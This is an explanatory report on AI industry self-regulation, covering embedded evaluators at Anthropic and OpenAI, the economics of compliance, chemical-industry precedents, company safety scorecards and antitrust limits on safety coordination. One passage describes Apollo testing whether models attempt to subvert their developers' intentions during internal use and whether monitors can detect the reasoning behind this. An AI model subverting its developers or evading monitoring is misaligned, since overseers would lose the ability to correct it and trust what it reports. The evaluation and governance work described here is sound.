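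Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because publishing the missing details could increase the risk METR was assessing. It is also convenient for Anthropic, since the same details are commercially valuable. Outsiders can't tell whether any particular redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons.

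METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator trying only to please its host would probably have left this out. But METR can't make Anthropic act on it. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its safety policy, so the company will decide whether the threshold matters in this case.

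#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary, and Transluce describes its own in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it decides on any request for further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

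OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction matters because the 2026 incidents happened during testing. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In 2024, OpenAI gave that committee the power to delay a release, so a bad finding will at least reach people who could act on it.

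Apollo's assessment comes closest to a conventional audit because it starts from four claims that could turn out to be false: training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people will work on this for four months. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

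All of this falls short of the access an employee has, as Transluce itself says. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argued that an investigation can't be truly independent if its subject has the final say over much of what investigators examine.

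OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It and Transluce have agreed to a broader follow-up in early 2027, though the details aren't final. A company might reasonably start small with people who will see its most valuable secrets. But Altman had promised employee-like access in September without mentioning a smaller first phase, and Anthropic had given METR something close to it within five weeks.

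A more basic gap, according to thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They are research into models and monitoring, and may prove very good, but an auditor under the Accord would also have to check the company's conduct.

Both companies have spent much of their effort on what evaluators may publish. INPO's history suggests that secrecy is less of a problem when the findings reach people who can put pressure on the operator. INPO keeps its reports private, but shares them with rival chief executives, an insurer that can charge more and a regulator that can close the plant. No such group has to read METR's report on Anthropic. Until one does, evaluators depend on publication, because public embarrassment is the main pressure they can apply.

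### Employees who talk to evaluators

An evaluator also learns a lot from conversations with company staff, who know which tests a team skipped and which results worried people. Von Arx told NPR that they "help you find your blind spots". A company can discourage these conversations without changing its agreement with the evaluator.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, thezvi reports, had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to embedding external assessors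 and working closely with independent safety organisations.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence and a company can have good reasons to protect sensitive information even from people it trusts. The effect on other employees is the same either way. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. This is one side's account, but employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs in such a dispute would have reason to be careful.

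OpenAI's new rules at least make clear what is allowed. Apollo can talk freely to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These rules protect Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but they also prevent an unapproved employee who thinks a manager has hidden a bad test result from discussing it privately with Apollo.

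## Sanctions, and why members comply or cheat

An auditor's report that a company skipped a test doesn't by itself give the company a reason to run the next one. Managers who want to release a model will weigh the delay from testing against any penalty the association might impose, which may be small in a voluntary association.

### When compliance pays

A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if

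*c* < *pS* + *V*

- *c* is the net cost of compliance: what the company loses by following the rule, minus anything it gains, such as finding a fault before its customers do.
- *p* is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the association detects a breach.
- *S* is the sanction, meaning the total cost of the penalty to the company, whether it takes the form of a fine or of sales lost through bad publicity.
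- *V* is the value of membership that the company expects to lose by cheating.

Suppose the rule requiring a virology test 20 days before release delays a model by the full 20 days, and each day costs the company $10 million. Compliance then costs $200 million. If the association has a 10% chance of detecting a breach, and the sanction is all the company would lose by cheating, the company will comply only if the sanction exceeds $2 billion, because a 10% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $200 million.

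| Chance of detection | Sanction must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $4 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion |
| 25% | $800 million |
| 50% | $400 million |
| 100% | $200 million |

Better detection can replace a heavier fine. If an auditor with access to the log of model versions raises the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the fine needed to deter cheating falls by four-fifths.

A member of a voluntary association can also resign instead of paying a fine, so the association can't count on collecting more than the value the company places on staying. Expulsion can't take more than that value from the company either. If the association expels only the members it catches cheating, *V* equals *pM*, where *M* is the full value of membership. With no fine and a 10% chance of detection, *M* also has to exceed $2 billion.

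Companies seem to pay about $500,000 a year to belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), so membership is presumably worth at least that much to them. But confidential notices about jailbreaks are very unlikely to be worth $2 billion to any of them. Membership of INPO, the nuclear industry's body, is worth far more to a utility than FMF membership is to an AI company, because the utility would struggle to run a reactor without it.

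The cost of compliance also depends on what competitors do, so companies' expectations of one another could determine whether a rule holds, even if the auditors and the fine stay the same. Suppose a delay costs each company $50 million if everyone waits, but $200 million if a rival releases first. If the association has a 10% chance of detecting a breach and fines offenders $1 billion, the expected fine is $100 million. Each company will then wait if it expects the others to wait, but cheat if it expects a rival to release first.

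The condition leaves out a lot, including the motives of individuals. Engineers may follow a safety rule because they think the danger is real, and a chief executive who plans to leave next year may not care about a fine that arrives in three years. Nobody outside a company knows *c* precisely. The condition is most useful for spotting rules that have little chance of working. Without detection or penalties, self-interested companies will comply only when compliance costs them nothing or makes them money.

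### Why weak programmes attract poor performers

Companies in the same industry share a reputation. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

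Each company therefore gains when the others run cleaner plants, even if it does nothing itself. Economists call this free riding. A company may not even need to join the association, because outsiders also benefit from its lobbying, as Nash points out in a study of trade associations' environmental codes.

Some companies pay to improve their industry's reputation even if smaller companies contribute nothing. A company as large as DuPont has so much at stake that the improvement can be worth the expense. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* concludes that companies took part in the chemical industry's programme because they wanted to keep it going, rather than for benefits that only members could get.

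Free riders can also do harm from inside a programme. A company with a bad record has the most to gain from a badge that makes it look like everyone else. After an accident, it can tell a court that it followed accepted industry practice. A company with a good record gains less and may have to share the blame for other members' accidents. If joining is easy and nobody checks, the programme will tend to attract the companies with the worst records, which is known as adverse selection. Companies may also make less effort after joining because the badge reduces the pressure on them, a problem called moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats both, along with free riding, as the main obstacles to self-regulation.

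Penalties can discourage bad companies from joining. *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared programmes run by four American trade associations. The programmes without explicit sanctions tended to attract the more polluting companies, while the forest and paper industry's programme, which expelled members, did not. Four programmes are too few to isolate the effect of expulsion, because the industries also differed in their products, their customers and the laws they had to follow.

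### Responsible Care

The best-studied case is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) launched in the United States in 1989. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently broke the code, but it had never expelled one for this when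 King and Lenox wrote.

Many economists expected companies to cheat if a programme had no formal penalties. Other scholars thought such a programme could still change companies, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, staff would absorb new values, and companies would learn useful techniques from one another. If these scholars were right, members should have cleaned up faster than non-members.

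King and Lenox could test this because US law requires factories above a certain size to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. They collected the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then calculated how much pollution a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and how far each facility was above or below that level.

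In 1990, companies that polluted more than expected for their size and branch were more likely to be members, as were large companies, well-known ones and those that mainly made chemicals. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

Members also improved more slowly. In the main company-level estimate, their yearly improvement relative to similar companies was 0.045 points lower than that of non-members, a small difference of about a ninth of a standard deviation. Compared with the years before Responsible Care, non-members' annual rate of reducing toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate rose by less than two.

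When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They concluded that the programme probably hadn't helped its members improve, but were more cautious about saying that it had slowed their improvement.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used more years of data and came to a harsher conclusion. It followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants whose owners didn't. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equal to nearly four years of reductions.

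Such studies are difficult because companies chose whether to join. Members may have polluted more because their plants were harder to clean up, rather than because of the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but don't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey. Local pressure there might persuade Dow to join, which would put its Louisiana plant in the programme too. That pressure wouldn't directly clean up the Louisiana plant, so any change there should come from the programme.

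This works only if Dow doesn't take what it learns in New Jersey and use it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically, but such tests can't prove it. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The earlier version, which used fewer plants and focused on pollution relative to a plant's workforce, found an increase in only some of its calculations.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticised the data King and Lenox had used to estimate changes in each facility's size. Factories had to report the ratio of this year's output to last year's, and many got it wrong. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 8 or 80 instead of 0.8.

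Both studies depend on what companies reported about their own emissions. If members counted more carefully than non-members, as King and Lenox acknowledge they might have, members would look dirtier relative to non-members than they were. The comparison could also miss a benefit to the whole industry. Toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period studied, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it. In that case the programme would have made non-members cleaner, and members would look worse by comparison.

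These studies also can't show what sanctions would have done. Responsible Care had no working penalties in those years, so researchers could compare companies in a weak programme with companies outside it, but not with companies in a strong one. The incentive condition predicts this failure when *p* and *S* are both close to zero, but the failure doesn't prove that a large fine would have fixed the programme.

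Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the cost of accidents in the US chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Their 2013 paper on the subject estimated that the programme had made accidents at members' plants considerably less likely, in roughly the same years that it did nothing to reduce pollution. One likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. Companies may need little more than good advice to prevent accidents that would ruin them.

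AI companies have both kinds of problem. A developer whose models are stolen loses valuable property, so it has its own reasons to adopt good security practices. But if its model helps a stranger make a pathogen, nearly all of the harm falls on other people.

### Outside certification and government inspectors

The chemical industry eventually accepted that self-assessment wasn't enough. When Lenox presented the findings again in 2002, an industry representative replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every company in Responsible Care had to be certified by an independent third party.

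*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents at members and similar non-members before and after the programme began requiring outside checks, using data on 1,460 facilities owned by 956 companies from 1995 to 2010. This is a better test of outside checking than the earlier studies, but the programme also introduced a new management system and a security programme within a few years of certification, and any of the three could have changed the accident rate. Certifiers also look mainly at how a company manages safety, and a company with good safety procedures can still emit a lot of pollution. The evidence that the programme was weak before certification is stronger than the evidence on how much certification helped.

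In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and often use third parties to check compliance. They also have a forum where members can negotiate new rules as circumstances change. AI associations have plenty of forums, but little outside pressure to discipline members and few third-party checks.

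Government inspections can make companies more likely to keep their private promises, even when the inspectors aren't enforcing those promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that looked for, reported and fixed their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors.

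Facilities were less likely to keep a commitment to police themselves if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. This complicates the incentive condition, in which a bigger threat always helps. A company that promises reform under threat of punishment may mainly want to end the regulator's scrutiny. Facilities with poor records, where the public most needed self-policing to work, were also less likely to follow through.

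Short and Toffel's study is observational too. Regulators don't choose which plants to inspect at random, so heavily inspected plants may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. The study also doesn't show how companies behave when nobody inspects them, which is closer to the position of most AI developers in the United States. The White House wants the six companies that signed its Accord to hire auditors, but no federal inspector regularly visits the companies to check whether the auditors do good work.

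### The 2023 White House commitments

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House were a large test of promises without penalties. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments and no penalty for breaking them.

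In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to attack its models in search of weaknesses. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

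The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Apple had much less time than the others, since it signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made pictures and sound | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
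| Attacking models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The weights are the numbers in a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's controls. The paper gives two averages for this item because Palantir gets no points in the summary but full marks in the detailed results. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

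The scores fit the incentive condition fairly well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. None met the criterion on helping citizens understand the technology, which brings in little money. The scores on securing model weights are harder to interpret, because a company has a strong commercial reason to prevent theft but also a good reason not to publish how it does so. A zero could mean either poor security or a sensible decision not to disclose it.

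Some of the high scores are generous. Companies that don't make pictures or sound automatically passed the questions about marking them, which helped raise that average to 92%. All 16 got a point for joining a forum on safety because all belonged to a government consortium. Wang and colleagues also credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The commitments were so vague that the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them.

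The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The FMF's publications and information exchange may have helped a little. Membership itself earned most members a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, but one point out of 30 explains only a tenth of the gap.

Selection is a more likely explanation. The FMF admits only companies that can document their safety work, and the study gave points for that kind of document. Four of the six had founded the FMF, and all six were among the first companies to sign the commitments. Inflection signed just as early but never joined the FMF, and it scored only 36.7%. So the FMF seems to have avoided Responsible Care's problem of attracting companies with poor records, but the scores don't show that joining changed any company's behaviour.

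The scores also don't show that the commitments changed what the companies did, because nobody measured what they would have done otherwise. Some had been testing their models and paying people to report flaws for other reasons. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what evidence would count as success, fit the company that makes them, and require a public report on progress. They praise Anthropic for publishing a page that matches each of its promises with what it has done, which the other companies could easily copy.

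### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores companies more broadly, twice a year. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators from watermarking to whistleblower policies. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A+ to F in six areas.

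Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. The experts were harshest about plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, where no company got more than a D+.

The index also recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally stop development if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

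Some of the companies said that their pledges now depended on what competitors did. They also said they would support a pause in AI development, but only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. The incentive condition would lead you to expect this when a company loses far more by stopping alone than by stopping with others. A pause by one careful company might hand the lead to a careless one, so the reasoning isn't necessarily cynical. But the proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so no company can yet break them.

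Unlike an index that grades companies, an association can write down what triggers a pause, check that every member has stopped, and penalise any member that restarts early. A company that pledges alone can rewrite its pledge and risk nothing worse than a lower grade.

The grades call for some caution. The Future of Life Institute says it relies mainly on public information, can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also has difficulty telling a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. A developer that keeps excellent tests secret can therefore score worse than one that publishes mediocre tests.

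Two of the indicators reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the index's publisher. One records whether a company filled in the institute's survey, which five of the nine did. The other records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reasonably oppose a prohibition and still test its models well. These are only two of 37 indicators, but readers can't work out how much either one counted, because the experts could weight the indicators within each area as they liked and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

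The index may also treat Chinese companies unfairly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), an earlier edition, acknowledged that it graded companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already had rules for advanced AI. For the 2026 edition, the experts received a summary of Chinese regulation to use when interpreting the evidence. That should help, but readers still won't know how much of DeepSeek's F reflects missing documents.

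The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their models, ranks companies quite differently (Stanford University, 2025). Of the six companies in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. Yet OpenAI came first in the study of the White House commitments and second in the *AI Safety Index*. These projects measure different things at different times, so their results don't contradict one another, but the differences make it risky to treat any single ranking as a measure of how safe a company is.

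Public scores can still act as a mild sanction. A bad grade gives journalists something to report and employees something to cite when they argue for change, and it costs the association nothing. But the threat is weaker when a company can improve its grade by publishing a better document, or avoid embarrassment by publishing less. King and Lenox could expose the chemical companies because the law made every large factory report its emissions, whether or not its owners wanted to. There are no comparable figures for what AI developers do before they release a model.

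### What AI associations can do to a member

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had not expelled anyone by June 2026, when all six companies that had ever joined were still members. It could have warned or suspended a member privately, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

The FMF's published documents don't describe a disciplinary system, although its unpublished information-sharing agreement may contain penalties. Its strongest practical sanction is probably informal, since five of the six members can stop sharing information with the other.

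C2PA has more concrete power, because it could impose commercial penalties without collecting fines. If it removed a product from its list of conforming products, the product would lose a selling point. If it stopped trusting an authority's certificates, software that checks credentials could stop accepting new signatures made with them. C2PA could use these penalties against the maker of a camera that records false information about a picture, but not against a company that tests a dangerous model badly.

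MLCommons can embarrass a developer by publishing a poor grade for its chatbot, but this doesn't punish the developer for breaking a rule, because no rule requires a good grade. In the best-known departure from Partnership on AI, the digital-rights group Access Now resigned rather than being expelled, because it thought the member companies weren't changing.

It is unclear whether any of these other associations has disciplined a member. A company that disappears from a membership list may have broken a rule or stopped paying its fees. An association also has little reason to announce that it has punished a company that funds it, although an announcement would do more than a private letter to convince other members that the rules were serious.

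SAFA's founders could still choose a stronger sanction, such as a deposit. Each company would hand money to an independent trustee when it joined, and would forfeit some of it if an outside panel found that it had broken a rule. A company couldn't avoid the fine by resigning, because the trustee would already hold the money. If complying meant a delay that cost $200 million, and cheating had a 50% chance of being detected, each founder would have to deposit more than $400 million to make cheating unprofitable. Companies that spend billions on computing could afford that, but they would be giving outsiders the power to keep it. An association of competitors would also need legal advice before it fined one of them. FINRA can fine brokers and ban them from the industry because US law gives it that authority.

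## What the law forbids and what it adds

An AI association has no such authority. If it fines a member or makes that member hold back a product, its members have agreed to restrain a competitor, which is the kind of agreement competition law exists to stop.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Prosecutors can treat the worst ones as crimes, which carry fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Customers and competitors who lose money can sue for three times their losses.

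### Why agreements among competitors are suspect

Companies hurry to improve their products partly because they expect a competitor to do it first if they don't. If they all agree to wait, that pressure disappears and customers have no better product to switch to. An agreement to shut a company out of the market does similar damage, because the excluded company might have offered something better.

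Competitors have also used technical cooperation to delay safer products. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring for years to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the conspiracy. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler, in technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. An AI association could do similar harm if its members were expected not to exceed its minimum testing standard.

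*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, sets out the two ways US courts judge such agreements. Some are illegal "per se", whatever their effects or motives. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers, or restrict output solely to limit competition. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

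Holland & Knight expects the choice between these two approaches to decide any case about an AI slowdown. If a court saw the slowdown as simply an agreement to restrict output, it would probably refuse to consider a safety argument.

### Safety arguments in court

Even under the rule of reason, companies can't defend an agreement on safety grounds by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The Supreme Court held this in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had picked an engineer, which kept them from competing on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the claim was true, and said that anyone who believes competition is dangerous should take the argument to Congress.

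The 1978 decision is awkward for anyone defending a coordinated AI slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse. That may well be right, but it is close to the argument the engineers made and lost. A safety rule has a better chance if its defenders can show that it helps the market work, for example by letting a hospital compare two chatbots on a shared test.

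Members of a standards body can misuse its name against a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code that most US states have adopted. Hydrolevel sold a device with a time delay that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading competitor was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee for that part of the code. He and his colleagues arranged for someone to send ASME a question about time delays. The subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply implying that such devices were unsafe, and the competitor's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though ASME had neither approved the reply nor benefited from it.

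In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a vote by the National Fire Protection Association on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside walls. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steelmakers argued that governments routinely turned the code into law, and that companies may lobby for laws that hurt their competitors. The Court replied that a private association isn't a legislature, especially when people with a financial interest cast the votes. It also recognised that private safety standards can benefit buyers if the association's procedures keep members from biasing the result.

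Both cases matter to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), whose founders intend to decide which models need evaluation and to certify auditors. A developer subject to its tests, or an auditor it refused to certify, could claim that three competitors had used a safety process against it.

In 2004 Congress gave standards bodies some protection. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work is judged under the rule of reason rather than the per se rule, and pays only actual damages if it loses. To qualify, it has to be open to affected parties, balance their interests, work by consensus and hear appeals, so SAFA would have a legal reason to give Meta, smaller developers and outside experts a real part in writing its standards. The law protects the organisation but not the companies that take part. An older law gives joint research ventures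 similar treatment, but it leaves out most agreements that restrict what members research on their own, so it would do little to protect a slowdown.

### The request for a waiver

The legal difficulty in Amodei's plan is its second step, in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. According to Holland & Knight, the companies might set checkpoints. For example, once a model could break into software at a certain rate, its developer would need specified safety certifications before developing it further. The companies might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

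Within days, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed. He said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't think the companies needed a waiver. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that the talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow development. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, since Amodei was asking about a riskier kind of agreement.

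FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He argued that regulation makes it harder for new companies to enter the market, and an exemption would then let established ones stop competing with each other. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he had called competition among language model developers healthy, pointing to their almost weekly releases. A coordinated slowdown would make releases less frequent and so take away his evidence of healthy competition.

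Former officials who disagree with Ferguson about much else have also opposed an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Most of the antitrust specialists who answered anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw some value in official guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

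The companies have a reasonable case too. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from joint testing and information sharing that would reduce catastrophic risks. Companies also have less official guidance since the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The government asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

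New guidance would help, but it would only tell companies what the agencies intend to do, and private plaintiffs could still sue. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They will have to show that the companies agreed. Several executives praising the same essay is fairly weak evidence of that, but the lawsuit gives every company's lawyers a reason to be careful about what its executives say.

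The White House can't remove the risk informally either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court said that tacit approval would have given them no immunity. By the same reasoning, the president's hosting of the White House Accord signing doesn't protect the six companies that signed it from antitrust law when they meet to set standards.

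The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under the agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much narrower exemption, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable relays a report that Congress was adding this exemption to its annual defence bill. The exemption would help the information exchange at the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), but as described it wouldn't cover an agreement to slow AI development.

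### Sharing tests and agreeing to slow down

Sharing test methods and agreeing to slow down both count as "coordination on safety", which is one reason the debate over the waiver got confused. The law treats them very differently. An agreement to slow down gives competitors some control over when a company releases its model, while sharing test methods leaves that decision with the company.

The closest official precedent for sharing is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the FTC and the Justice Department. The agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information, such as the signs of a particular attack, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but that sharing prices, output, costs or business plans could raise those concerns. Mondaq applies the same reasoning to AI: warnings about a model's weaknesses look much like the exchanges the agencies approved, but discussions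 of release dates or investment in training don't.

No court has ruled on the agreements below, so the risks are estimates from the older cases.

| What the companies agree | What each still decides alone | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| To publish a common test for help with pathogens | Whether to run it and what to do about the result | Low |
| To warn one another about jailbreaks | How to respond | Low, if the warnings leave out business plans |
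| To recognise only certified auditors | Which certified auditor to hire | Moderate, because an excluded auditor could sue |
| To test every model for at least 20 days before release | The release date after those 20 days | Substantial |
| To train no model above a set size for a year | Very little about its next model | High |

The 20-day rule is the hardest to judge. It delays products, but its purpose is to find out whether they are dangerous, and each company still chooses its own release date afterwards. Its defenders would have to explain why companies need to agree on 20 days. A court might find that companies could get the same benefit with less harm by each publishing how long it tested and letting customers decide.

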